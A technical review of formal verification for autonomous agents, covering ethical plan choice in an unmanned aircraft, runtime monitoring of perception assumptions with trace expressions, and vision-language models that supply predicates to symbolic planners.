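Proofs about the agent are no weaker if the layer is a Java class, but the engineer still needs a complete list of the predicates the layer can post, and this list is harder to compile than for a Gwendolen layer. A Java class can change the shared beliefs anywhere in its code and can build a predicate's name at runtime, so searching the code is more likely to miss one.

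A layer written as a plain Java class would also be harder to verify. An engineer could in principle check a Gwendolen layer with AJPF, just like the agent, but a Java class has no beliefs or goals that a formula could be about, so the engineer would need other tools. For a few threshold rules, ordinary testing may well be enough.

### Patterns over time

Most thresholds have a weakness because they are applied to one reading at a time. If an obstacle is about 40 cm away and the sensor readings vary slightly, the obstacle belief will keep appearing and disappearing, and a child's rule that responds to each appearance would trigger repeatedly.

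Dennis and colleagues said in 2016 that their abstraction engines relied almost entirely on thresholds. They wanted to define predicates by patterns of events instead, and returned to stream processing, now with existing tools such as Esper and ETALIS. A programmer could require three consecutive readings below 40 cm before the layer posts `obstacle`, or define an approaching obstacle by a series of shrinking distances. A pattern could also match two seconds without any reading, which would detect the silent sensors that the satellite code ignored.

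A predicate defined this way becomes true later than one based on a single reading. With a reading every tenth of a second, waiting for three in a row adds 0.2 seconds. This delay is harmless for a slow LEGO robot, but in a car it would use up part of the reaction time that the distance formula allows. In 2016 the group was only planning to use stream processing.

### Agents on the Robot Operating System

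The group later built a general interface between Gwendolen and ROS. ROS topics correspond closely to the channels in the revised rules. Agents can use the interface to publish commands and subscribe to sensor data, according to the RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for hazardous environments. Researchers have tried it with simulations of several robots, including NASA's Curiosity rover. When an agent chooses an action, a Java environment processes and publishes it on the matching topic, so reification again happens outside the agent's language.

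The interface's speed remains an open question. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022) says that nobody had compared its performance with that of the traditional approach. The paper also suggests that the interface could be slow because it relies on Rosbridge, a tool designed mainly to connect web applications to ROS, but it does not base this concern on measurements.

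## An unmanned aircraft choosing the least bad option: ethical facts supplied from outside

The waste-sorting arm received predicates about the objects in front of it. An agent that has to choose between dangerous options also needs predicates about what each option might do, for instance that a landing could hit people. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe such an agent and a proof that it chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". They introduced the method in a 2013 conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, for an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. The details below come mostly from that paper.

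### When the normal plans run out

In ordinary flight the agent uses plans that a programmer wrote to comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. The researchers assume that these plans are ethical and already verified. Difficulties start when no plan applies, or when the agent has tried one and it hasn't worked. Ethan, their extension of Gwendolen, then does the following:

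1. It excludes any plan that the agent has already tried for the current goal.
2. If none is left, it sends the goal to an external route planner, with a list of the ethical concerns that matter in the current situation.
3. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it risks violating.
4. The agent carries out the most ethical plan. If that fails, it moves on to the next.

The planner receives the concerns but not their ranking. Dennis and colleagues could have let the planner make the whole choice, but they preferred to keep the aircraft's ethical policy private. The prototype uses "hard-coded pseudo-planners", one for each scenario, rather than a general planner, so in practice the researchers attached the labels by hand.

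### How the agent ranks its options

The policy starts from four general concerns. Harming people is the worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property. These concerns are too general to apply directly, because a movement that is harmless in the air can hit somebody when the aircraft is on the ground. Each phase of flight therefore has its own list of concrete concerns. The notation E(c, φ, i) means that in context c, the outcome φ is a violation of rank i, where a higher rank is worse.

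To compare two plans, the agent looks at the worst violation of each. The plan whose worst violation has the lower rank is more ethical. If the two are level, the agent goes down the ranks until it finds one where the plans have different numbers of violations, and prefers the plan with fewer. (The printed definition contains a slip. It compares the second plan's violations with themselves, so its first condition can never be true.)

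Under this rule, no number of minor violations can outweigh a single more serious one. The rule also doesn't account for how likely a harm is or how many people it would affect, so a slight risk of hitting one person gets the same label as a near certainty of hitting fifty.

In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and doesn't get out of the way. The pilot may be malicious or just badly trained. These concerns apply while the agent tries to avoid it:

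| Concern | Rank |
|---|---|
| φ₁: follow the rule to turn right | 2 |
| φ₂: stay above 500 feet | 2 |
| φ₃: do not collide with objects on the ground | 3 |
| φ₄: do not collide with aircraft | 4 |

The agent first turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. All its ordinary plans would only turn it right again, so it asks the planner, which returns three options:

| Plan | Concerns it may violate | Ranks |
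|---|---|---|
| Turn left | φ₁ | 2 |
| Return to base | φ₄ | 4 |
| Make an emergency landing | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ | 2, 3, 4 |

The agent turns left, because breaking a traffic rule is less serious than risking a collision. The other aircraft matches this turn too. Both remaining plans have a violation of rank 4, but the landing adds one of rank 3. The agent therefore returns to base, and this plan succeeds.

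The agent treats the collision as avoided once it no longer believes that an aircraft is approaching head-on. If the sensor lost track of an aircraft that was still there, the agent would drop its goal and go back to cruising.

### What the model checker established

During the check, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, so AJPF explored every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved one property for each concern. The one for φ₃ is

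□(**B** concern(φ₃) ⇒ **B** others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

Here concern(φ₃) means that the chosen plan violates φ₃, and others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]) means that every plan not yet tried violates φ₃ or φ₄. The agent therefore risks hitting something on the ground only if every other option is at least as bad. Checking each property took little compute (21 to 25 seconds and 54 states), but the scenario has only three labelled plans, and the team left open how well the method scales.

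These properties can reveal a wrong ranking because they state the intended order of concerns independently of the program. This is useful in another of the paper's scenarios, where the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (2). Turning right risks harm to the aircraft (1) and a member of staff (3), and continuing straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft (4). The agent should turn left, and according to the paper, it does.

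The published program has the four ranks in reverse, with damage to the aircraft itself at 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 1. Under the paper's rule, that agent would continue straight into the manned aircraft. The working prototype presumably used consistent numbers, since otherwise a property like those above would have failed, because neither of the other plans endangers the manned aircraft.

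The four properties don't capture the whole choice rule, though. If the agent chose the emergency landing over the return to base after the failed left turn, it would break the rule, but all four properties would still hold. They would hold because the only other plan left, the return to base, violates φ₄, and φ₄ is on every list. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option, but they don't give them.

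### Changing one label

The planner labelled the left turn only as a breach of the right-turn rule. But the other aircraft had just matched the agent's previous turn, so a left turn might well end in a collision too. A different planner could reasonably have added φ₄ to that label.

With that one change, the left turn has violations of rank 2 and rank 4, while the return to base has only one, of rank 4, so the agent now tries returning to base first. AJPF would have to run again because the labels are part of the scenario, but all four properties still hold. The return to base violates φ₄, and so does each of the alternatives. If the return fails, the agent turns left, and the only remaining plan, the emergency landing, also violates φ₄.

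Both versions of the agent therefore pass the same check, although they act differently in the same emergency. Which is safer depends on how the other pilot flies. Whoever decides how likely a collision must be before a plan is labelled φ₄ effectively chooses between the two versions. This threshold is similar to the pressure limit for a broken thruster, but setting it also means deciding how much danger to other people is acceptable.

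A missing label can do more harm. In a third scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites:

| Landing site | Ranks of the violations | Ranks if the planner misses the people |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people in it | 5, 2 | 2 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

The agent chooses the road. The road and the field under the power lines share the same worst violation, damage to critical infrastructure, but the field also has a violation of rank 3. If the planner overlooks the people in the other field, landing there appears to involve nothing worse than flying below 500 feet, so the agent lands there. It has still followed its policy, since both alternatives also violate the 500-foot rule. The agent assumes that a hazard is absent if it has no label for it, just as the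 satellite's agent assumed that x was not broken if it had no broken(x).

The 2016 article uses a version of this scenario with a fourth option, an empty field that violates nothing. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report that AJPF checked the agent with every combination of the four options and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. These checks vary which sites the planner offers but keep each site's label fixed.

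The 2013 paper concludes that the agent will certainly always make the most ethical choice. This claim is too strong, because the result depends on both the policy and the labels. The 2016 wording, "to the best of its beliefs", is better. *Formal Raising* (2026) likewise describes the result as a choice "according to a specified policy".

### A simulator that predicts the harm

Labels can also come from a simulation of each option. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a design that Winfield and colleagues had tried on small wheeled robots. One robot has to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other robots play humans walking towards the hole, and the first robot can divert them by getting in their way.

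Before each move, a simulator predicts the outcome of every available action, such as a human in the hole or a collision. A component called the consequence engine keeps the actions with the lowest total harm to humans, and then, from those, the ones with the least harm to the robot. The robot picks whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target.

Unlike the aircraft agent, this engine adds up harms. In an example from Winfield and colleagues, a collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10, so three people in collisions, with a total of 12, would count as worse than one person in the hole. If a fall ranked higher than a collision, the aircraft's rule would never count the three collisions as worse.

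For the proof, Dennis and colleagues replaced the simulator with a program that attached outcomes at random to four abstract actions. Each action could have any selection of four outcomes, in which a human or the robot falls or collides, giving 16 yes-or-no choices and therefore 65,536 combinations. AJPF established that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do so too. This check includes every possible set of predictions, so it covers wrong labels as well as right ones, unlike the check on the head-on aircraft.

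A second experiment shows that such a proof may guarantee little about what happens to the humans. The team put the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two people who each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at every step. They exported the program to Prism, which calculated that the first person never falls in and the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875.

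The engine follows its rule in all of these runs. The robot's first move always takes it to a far corner, the safe square nearest its target, because nobody is in danger yet. The simulator predicts the result of only one action at a time, so it gave no warning about that move. By the time the second person approaches the hole, the hole lies between that person and the robot. The exact probability means little outside this crude grid. In the physical experiments with two "humans", the robot rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

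### Why the group accepts this division of labour

As with the group's other agents, the original motive is to provide evidence for certification. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), which Dennis and Fisher co-wrote, argues that full formal verification of a complete, complex system is unrealistic because some parts are not symbolic and the whole is too complicated. On this view, a proof about one component is still useful as part of the evidence.

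Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, also argue that different ethical concerns need different kinds of evidence. A simulator can predict collisions, but it is little use for judging whether a robot is undermining somebody's free will, and it would probably struggle to predict how private information spreads within a family. They therefore propose a separate component for each kind of concern, which would pass its findings to a single "arbiter" that makes the decision. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from checking whether the evidence is accurate.

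They also acknowledge a weakness in the systems they survey, including their own. The case studies either gather evidence in very simple ways or rely on "some oracle" to provide it, and they call this part of the field particularly under-explored. An early system by Ronald Arkin and colleagues, meant to restrain autonomous weapons, has the same gap because it assumes that the machine can identify its targets accurately despite the confusion of battle.

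### When describing the facts decides the case

The division of labour assumes that one component can supply the facts and another can make the ethical judgements. A case in Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper casts doubt on this. They use the case to argue that a system can be wrong even after the people affected have approved its values, but it is also a serious objection to treating labels as neutral inputs.

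In this case, an agent for a smart home faces a fire at night, and the occupants can find their way out only if the lights are on. The agent follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the principle forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

The developers gave the occupants' safety a value of 10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1 because lighting uses energy. Turning on the lights lets people see, so they can leave and be safe. The lights being on is therefore a bad consequence that is the means to a good one, so the principle forbids the evacuation and the house does not carry it out, even though its overall value is +9.

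The developers could not agree on a solution at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards describing energy use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The −1 then belongs to the energy use, which doesn't help anyone to escape, so the objection to the lights disappears. This changes only the description of one consequence, not the fire, the cost of the energy or the ethical principle.

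Better sensors could correct a planner's failure to notice people in a field, but no sensor can determine whether the cost of electricity is part of the lights being on. Whoever writes the labels, whether an engineer or a language model, makes such decisions too.

Dennis and Fisher propose checking the agent against scenarios where the right answer is clear. For example, the house should always evacuate its occupants in a fire, day or night. This would expose the fault with the lights, but only if somebody thinks of that scenario. Another approach is the "ethical Turing test", which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) credits to Konstantine Arkoudas and colleagues. It compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. It tests the labels as well as the ranking only if the ethicist sees the original situation. An ethicist who saw only the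 labels in the landing example would also choose the field with people in it.

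## Monitoring the predicates at run time

All the checks so far happen before the machine is in use, and they depend on assumptions about the predicates the agent will receive. Some assumptions are about whether the predicates are true, for example that a field with people in it always gets the right label. Others are about which predicates can occur together or in what order, and engineers often add these because the model checker can't finish without them. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to check the second kind while the machine is running.

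An engineer writes the assumptions down once, in a formal notation. Software uses this description to generate both a narrower verification environment for AJPF and a monitor, a program that compares the actual predicates with the description and reports any mismatch. The same group developed the idea in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) and *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021).

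### Trace expressions

The notation, called a trace expression, describes a set of permitted sequences of events. In each event, either the abstraction engine adds a shared belief b (written bel(b)) or removes it (written not_bel(b)), or the agent performs an action. In the following table, θ is an event type, and τ, τ₁ and τ₂ are trace expressions.

| Expression | Permitted sequences |
|---|---|
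| ε | only the empty sequence |
| θ : τ | an event of type θ, then a sequence from τ |
| τ₁ · τ₂ | a sequence from τ₁, then one from τ₂ |
| τ₁ ∨ τ₂ | any sequence from τ₁ or τ₂ |
| τ₁ ∧ τ₂ | any sequence that is in both |
| τ₁ ∣ τ₂ | a sequence from each, interleaved in any way |
| θ ≫ τ | any sequence that is in τ once events outside θ are ignored |

One assumption in the 2021 paper is that the driver of a car with cruise control accelerates only when it is safe. With acc as short for driver_accelerates, the trace expression is:

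```
When1 = (bel(safe) : When2)
        ∨ ((not_bel(acc) : ε) ∨ (not_bel(safe) : ε)) · When1

When2 = (bel(acc) : When3) ∨ (not_bel(safe) : When1)
        ∨ ((bel(safe) : ε) ∨ (not_bel(acc) : ε)) · When2

When3 = (not_bel(acc) : When2)
        ∨ ((bel(acc) : ε) ∨ (bel(safe) : ε)) · When3
```

When1 describes the situation where neither belief is present, When2 the one where only safe is present, and When3 the one where both are. The last line of each equation covers events that change nothing, such as removing a belief that is already absent. No equation describes a driver who accelerates when safe is absent.

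The monitor starts in When1 and looks for an option that matches the next event. It accepts this sequence:

1. bel(safe) leads from When1 to When2.
2. bel(acc) leads to When3.
3. not_bel(acc) leads back to When2.
4. not_bel(safe) leads back to When1.

Now suppose the gap to the car in front closes while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. The first two events are the same, but the third is not_bel(safe). When3 has no option for this event, so the monitor reports a violation.

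The order of updates can also cause a false alarm. If the driver releases the pedal just as the gap becomes too short, the layer has to remove both the acc and safe beliefs. The monitor accepts this if the layer removes acc first but reports a violation if it removes safe first, even though the driver did not violate the assumption.

### From the same description to a verification environment

For the model checker, the software lists the sets of beliefs that satisfy the assumptions and generates a Java program that picks one at random after each action. AJPF then explores every choice, as it does in the unrestricted environment. Cruise control has 16 possible sets, and the assumption about acceleration excludes the four that contain acc without safe, leaving 12. The 2018 papers also assume that the driver never presses both pedals at once, leaving ten.

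The method works only if the environment covers everything the monitor accepts. Otherwise the machine could leave the verified range without triggering an alarm. The longer 2018 paper contains an error of this kind, at least in print. Its formula for the permitted sets joins two incompatible events with "if and only if", so exactly one must hold. The driver would then always be pressing one of the pedals, and only four sets would remain. AJPF would never check a car that cruises with neither pedal pressed, but the monitor would accept it. The 2021 version uses "if … then" instead. In both papers, Ferrando and colleagues leave showing that the generated environment matches the trace expression to future work.

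Trace expressions are hard for non-specialists to write, so the 2021 paper adds a simpler language called EAASL, which a compiler translates into them. It offers three kinds of constraint:

- "When" allows one belief only while another is present, as in the example above.
- "Before" requires one belief or action to occur at some point before another belief.
- "Cause" requires a certain belief to follow a certain action.

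An assumption that is easy to read can still be wrong. The paper's second constraint for cruise control is that the car believes driver_accelerates before it believes at_speed_limit. The stated reason is that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit. But this agent is meant to reach the limit by itself, so on an ordinary drive the car may get there without the driver touching the accelerator. AJPF never checks that case, and the monitor should report a violation when it happens. EAASL could have expressed the intended idea better with a "before" constraint that starts from the agent's own action of accelerating. Even this version would fail if someone switched the system on at the speed limit.

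### What narrowing saves and what monitoring costs

For cruise control, the group checked that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. Requiring the car to have believed it is safe excludes the case described earlier, in which the driver switches the system on too close to another car.

| Experiment | Unrestricted environment | Narrowed environment |
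|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, short 2018 paper | 949 states, 18 min 55 s | 355 states, 4 min 45 s |
| Cruise control, longer 2018 paper | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| Cruise control, 2021 paper | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
| Mars rover, 2021 paper | ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

The absolute figures for cruise control vary a lot between papers, but in each case narrowing removed 60 to 66 per cent of the states. Part of the 2021 saving comes from the doubtful constraint about the speed limit, so it overstates what sound assumptions would achieve.

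The rover example is stronger evidence for the method, because AJPF could not finish the check without the constraints. In this example, an agent steers a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover between four points and moves its mast and arm along the way. There are eight shared beliefs, and therefore 256 possible sets of them. One constraint is that the mast is never both open and closed. Another is that a command to open the mast always causes the belief that it is open, so the proof doesn't cover a mast that jams.

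Monitoring takes little time. On a four-core computer, the monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for cruise control and 0.68 for the rover, in runs of up to about 500 events. The time didn't grow with the length of the run, as expected, because the trace expressions that EAASL produces never get longer as the monitor runs. Memory use hardly changed. The delay is negligible even in a car with a reaction time of half a second. A spacecraft's computer may be much slower, and Ferrando and colleagues didn't measure the monitor on one.

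### What the monitor detects and misses

Ferrando and colleagues tested the cruise-control monitor with an agent changed so that it no longer overrides the driver. The braking property is false for this agent in the unrestricted environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent it from ever braking. The property is true in the narrowed environment, because the driver there never accelerates when it is unsafe. In a motorway simulation, a driver accelerated when it was unsafe and caused a crash. The monitor logged a violation at the moment of the acceleration but did nothing to prevent the crash.

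As printed, the rules also make the monitor reject any belief missing from the engineer's list. This is a useful safeguard when someone compiled the list by hand, as with the satellites. The same check applies to actions, but in the published example it would raise a false alarm, because the agent's program can command the car to maintain its speed and the list of actions contains only accelerating and braking.

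In the rover simulation, the group made the mast fail to open. The belief that it was open never arrived, and the monitor reported a violation when the agent next commanded the wheels to turn. The monitor couldn't report the failure earlier because it has no clock and reacts only to events. If opening the mast had been the last command of the mission, the monitor would have raised an error only when the system shut down, because that is when it checks whether the sequence of events is allowed to end. While the system is running, a sensor that sends nothing triggers no alarm unless a constraint requires a certain event to come next.

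The monitor also misses a false predicate that fits the permitted pattern. If a camera fails to detect the car in front, the layer keeps `safe` among the shared beliefs, the driver accelerates, and the monitor accepts every event up to the collision. It would also miss the error if a sorting robot mistook a plastic fern for a plant. The monitor can find a perception error only if the error conflicts with another belief or with an action, for example when one sensor reports that the mast is open and another reports that it is closed.

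The monitor also does not check assumptions that nobody wrote into the description. For example, the generated environment, like the one for the satellites, changes beliefs only when the agent acts or sleeps, but the monitor accepts changes at any time.

### After an alarm

An alarm means the proof no longer covers what the machine is doing. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this needn't be dangerous. For example, a driver who presses both pedals at once violates an assumption, but the car may handle it well. The group leaves open how to tell harmless violations from serious ones.

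They propose that, during testing, the developer revise the assumption, generate a new environment, run AJPF again and resume monitoring, repeating these steps until the assumptions hold in practice. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026) presents "trace repair", which could help at this stage. It makes the smallest change needed for a recorded sequence to meet its specification, which shows the developer what went wrong.

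Ferrando and colleagues suggest three responses to a violation when the machine is in use: hand control to a human, switch to a failsafe system, or reason again about whether the current situation is safe. A later overview by Dennis adds logging the violation for analysis and doesn't recommend any one response.

The cruise-control test shows how hard this choice can be. Handing control to the driver would achieve little, because the violation is the driver accelerating towards another car. A failsafe that brakes would prevent the crash, but it would also override the driver, and the group had changed the agent to avoid doing that.

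It is also unclear when the proof applies again. If the driver releases the pedal, the beliefs return to a permitted combination. But AJPF checked only executions in which the assumptions held from the start, and the violation may have left the agent with beliefs or intentions that never occur in those executions. The engineer would have to show that the agent returns to a state that AJPF has explored, or restart it in such a state.

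If a monitor raises an alarm about the combination or order of predicates, properties that AJPF has proved in the unrestricted environment still hold. For example, the original cruise-control agent still accelerates only if it believes safe. It therefore makes sense to prove the most important safety properties without restrictions where possible, and to use the narrowed environment for properties about progress, such as finishing a patrol.

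### Uncertain and missing observations

The 2018 design treats every event as clear and complete, and Ferrando and colleagues leave noise and uncertainty in beliefs for later work. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) deals with ambiguous observations. In its example, an inspection rover's monitor sometimes can't tell a cut from a rust stain, or one kind of radiation from another. The engineer declares these observations indistinguishable.

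*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) describes how this approach works. The software rewrites the requirement to treat evidence for a statement and evidence against it as separate items. The monitor can then have neither, so it doesn't have to treat a possible cut as either definite or absent. This helps with confusions the engineer knows about, but if a classifier confidently reports a shadow as a cut and nobody has declared the two indistinguishable, the monitor accepts the report.

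Ancona and colleagues address missing events by adding probabilities to trace expressions. Their example is a rover that expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting autonomously, the message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, an order to drive at maximum speed with probability 0.05, an order to stop with probability 0.03, and an order to drive slowly with probability 0.02.

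If no message arrives on time, the rover keeps all four possibilities in mind, with these weights. Suppose the next message is "keep", which Earth sends only to a rover that is already under one of the three orders. This rules out the ping. Of the remaining weight of 0.10, half belongs to maximum speed, so that is now the most likely order. (This calculation uses the simpler of the paper's two methods, which doesn't take into account how likely "keep" is under each order.)

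The rover can recognise the gap because the messages follow a timetable. But if an abstraction engine posts a belief only when something changes, its silence may mean that nothing has changed or that a sensor has failed. A regular signal from each sensor would make such gaps visible.

Deciding what to assume is also harder for learned perception. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues point out that a neural network usually has no specification, may have millions of parameters, and may react to small changes in its surroundings. They therefore generate assumptions as part of the verification, whereas Ferrando and colleagues rely on an engineer to write them.

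Monitors for learned components have also been tested in real flights. Schirmer tried his with unmanned aircraft and reports that they effectively safeguarded both the machine-learning components and the flights.

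## Language and vision-language models that supply predicates to symbolic reasoners

For the satellites and cars, programmers wrote a separate test for each predicate, such as counting a thruster as broken if fuel pressure was below 1. The waste-sorting arm relied on a classifier for a fixed set of objects. A vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, may need neither hand-written tests nor such a classifier. An engineer gives it a list of predicates and perhaps a few examples, and the model decides which predicates are true of a picture, a step researchers call grounding.

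Most of the recent systems pass these predicates to a planner. Unlike a BDI agent, a planner searches for a new sequence of actions for each problem. The search starts from a description of the current situation, so one false predicate in that description can invalidate the whole plan.

### Finding out what is in the kitchen

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for household tasks in a simulated home. The agent first explores the rooms and collects the predicates the task requires, such as ON(apple, table) or INSIDE(apple, fridge). It then plans from these predicates and carries out the plan without updating them.

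At each step of the exploration, a vision-language model receives the goal, the current camera image, the facts so far and a list of possible moves. The agent can go to an object, open or close a container, look more closely, or stop. The model outputs the next move and the facts it finds in the image. An ordinary program, the harness, accepts a fact such as "the apple is in the fridge" only if views from several positions support it or the agent has tested it, for instance by picking the apple up and putting it back.

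This is stricter than the satellite's rule for thrusters, which relied on a single reading. It still can't catch every error, because a model that mistakes a pear for an apple from one side may well make the same mistake from the other.

For the planning phase, an engineer describes the possible actions in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), and two lists of effects: add(a), the predicates it makes true, and del(a), the ones it makes false. If s is the set of predicates that are currently true, then:

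```
a is applicable in s if    pre(a) ⊆ s
the state after a is       (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
```

As an invented example, suppose the task is to put the apple in the fridge, and the agent has explored and found the apple on the table and the fridge closed. The task has two preconditions: the agent is holding the apple, and the fridge is open.

A language model writes the plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software blocks every token that could not continue the name of an applicable action. At the start, the model can write "open fridge" or "pick up apple", but not "put apple in fridge". After each action, the software updates s and recomputes the permitted tokens. A plan made only of permitted actions may still never reach the goal, for example if it opens and closes the fridge forever, so a tree search compares many continuations and estimates how far each one is from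 the goal.

Every plan is therefore executable according to the PDDL description. Albinhassan and colleagues say the plans are also executable in the simulated home if the description of the actions is sound and each name refers to the right object. Elsewhere in the paper, they state another necessary condition, that the predicates the plan relies on are true. If s contains OPEN(fridge) but the fridge is shut, the plan fails even though the agent has identified the right fridge.

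The agent was tested on 200 problems in VirtualHome, which mostly involve moving several objects, and on 134 episodes in ALFWorld, which require more searching and include tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. Under "direct control", the model picks one action at a time based on the current image.

| Model | VirtualHome, direct control | VirtualHome, two phases | ALFWorld, direct control | ALFWorld, two phases |
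|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 5.5% | 94.5% | 1.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.0% | 99.5% | 6.0% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.5% | 99.0% | 26.9% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | not tested | 50.8% | not tested |

The Qwen models are small (4 to 27 billion parameters), so these figures don't show how well the strongest current models would do. The two phases also help less as the model improves. In VirtualHome, the benefit is 89 percentage points for the smallest model and 36.5 for the largest.

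Much of the benefit comes from the planning. When Qwen3.5 27B received the predicates from its own exploration and wrote plans without help, it solved 15.4 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks. Blocking inapplicable actions raised this to 32.3 per cent, and tree search alone raised it to 29.2 per cent. With both, the agent reached 95.5 per cent, so the predicates must have been good enough in nearly all these tasks.

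Predicates can be "good enough" without all being true, since a false predicate about a cupboard does no harm if the plan never uses the cupboard. The agent also didn't have to interpret a request in ordinary language, because a fixed program translated each benchmark's symbolic goal.

Albinhassan and colleagues traced each failure to its earliest cause. In VirtualHome, about 2.3 per cent of tasks failed, all because the exploration had produced a wrong or incomplete description. In ALFWorld, 4.5 per cent failed for this reason, and another 1.0 per cent failed despite a usable description. In a typical case, the model misses a fork that blends into the tabletop, so the description omits the fork and no planner can make up for the omission.

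### Naming objects and recovering relations

Success rates are a poor measure of individual predicates. In *SYMBOLIZER*, Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026) evaluated the predicates directly. Their system takes an image or a text description, along with the available predicates and the type of object each one accepts. The prompt also includes a few solved examples, three in most of these tests.

The vision-language model first lists the objects in the scene, giving each a name and a type. The software then makes the model choose each predicate's arguments from the listed objects of the right type. If "on" accepts two blocks, the model can output on(red, blue), but it can't use a table in place of a block or mention a block it hasn't listed. This prevents malformed predicates, but the model can still output on(blue, red) when the red block is on top, because both arguments are blocks.

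Azirar and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported items that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct items that the model reported):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Each cell in the following table gives the score for objects, then the score for predicates. A perfect answer scores 1. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which disks move between pegs and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.

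| Scene | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, photographs | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.958 / 0.883 |
| Blocks, 3D simulator | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.992 | 0.964 / 0.881 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 2D simulator | 1.000 / 0.986 | 1.000 / 0.898 | 1.000 / 0.846 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 3D simulator | 1.000 / 0.950 | 0.998 / 0.763 | 0.994 / 0.841 |
| Kitchen | 1.000 / 0.851 | 0.839 / 0.695 | 1.000 / 0.754 |

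The models identify objects almost perfectly in most scenes but are less reliable at identifying relations between them. In the kitchen scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Small found every object but still got many predicates wrong. Flash Lite also made mistakes identifying the objects, which led to further errors because it can't produce a predicate relating an object that is missing from its list of objects.

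Azirar and colleagues attribute the models' errors partly to predicates that never change, which the models have to infer from a few examples. In the Tower of Hanoi, these would include the disks' relative sizes. An engineer could specify such facts once, so the scores may understate how well the models would do in a system that uses them only for predicates that can change.

F1 also penalizes missing and false predicates almost equally. Suppose ten predicates are true of a scene. A model that reports nine of them and nothing else scores 0.947, and a model that reports all ten plus a false one scores 0.952. The difference between these errors is large for the cruise-control agent, since a missing `safe` only keeps the car from accelerating, while a false `safe` may lead to a crash.

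F1 is also a poor predictor of whether a planner will succeed. In another test, a planner received the correct description of the actions and the model's description of the scene and the goal. In the 2D blocks simulator, Mistral Small scored 0.969 for predicates, but the planner solved only 32 per cent of problems. In the 2D Tower of Hanoi, Flash Lite scored lower, at 0.898, but the planner solved 92 per cent. Errors in the goals, which the models had to derive from text, explain part of the difference. Flash Lite got every Hanoi goal right, while Mistral Small scored 0.890 for the blocks goals.

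A planner's success doesn't prove that the description it used is true either. Azirar and colleagues compared their system with ViLaIn, an earlier system that can return the planner's error messages to the language model for correction. On photographs of blocks, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in both conditions, two of these retries raised ViLaIn's planning success from 37 to 79 per cent. The F1 score for predicates rose only from 0.579 to 0.616, and the score for goals fell slightly. Azirar and colleagues explain that the system doesn't examine the scene again during a retry, and that retries favour descriptions the planner can use.

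SYMBOLIZER can also plan without a PDDL description of the actions, by using a simulator to find the result of each action. On the ViPlan benchmark, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it solved all the simple and medium blocks problems and 76 per cent of the hard ones. It solved 92, 88 and 40 per cent of the simple, medium and hard household problems. The results with blocks support Azirar and colleagues' conclusion that modern vision-language models already excel at grounding, but the kitchen results do not, since the best of the three models reached an F1 of 0.851 there.

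The formal definition gives each predicate a probability, but the working system sets every probability to 0 or 1, so the planner receives doubtful and obvious relations in the same form.

### Learning predicates from safety labels

Instead of using a general model, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, train a network for the predicates that appear in a set of safety rules. Their system, NEUPRO, judges from a single image whether a robot's situation is safe, but it doesn't choose actions.

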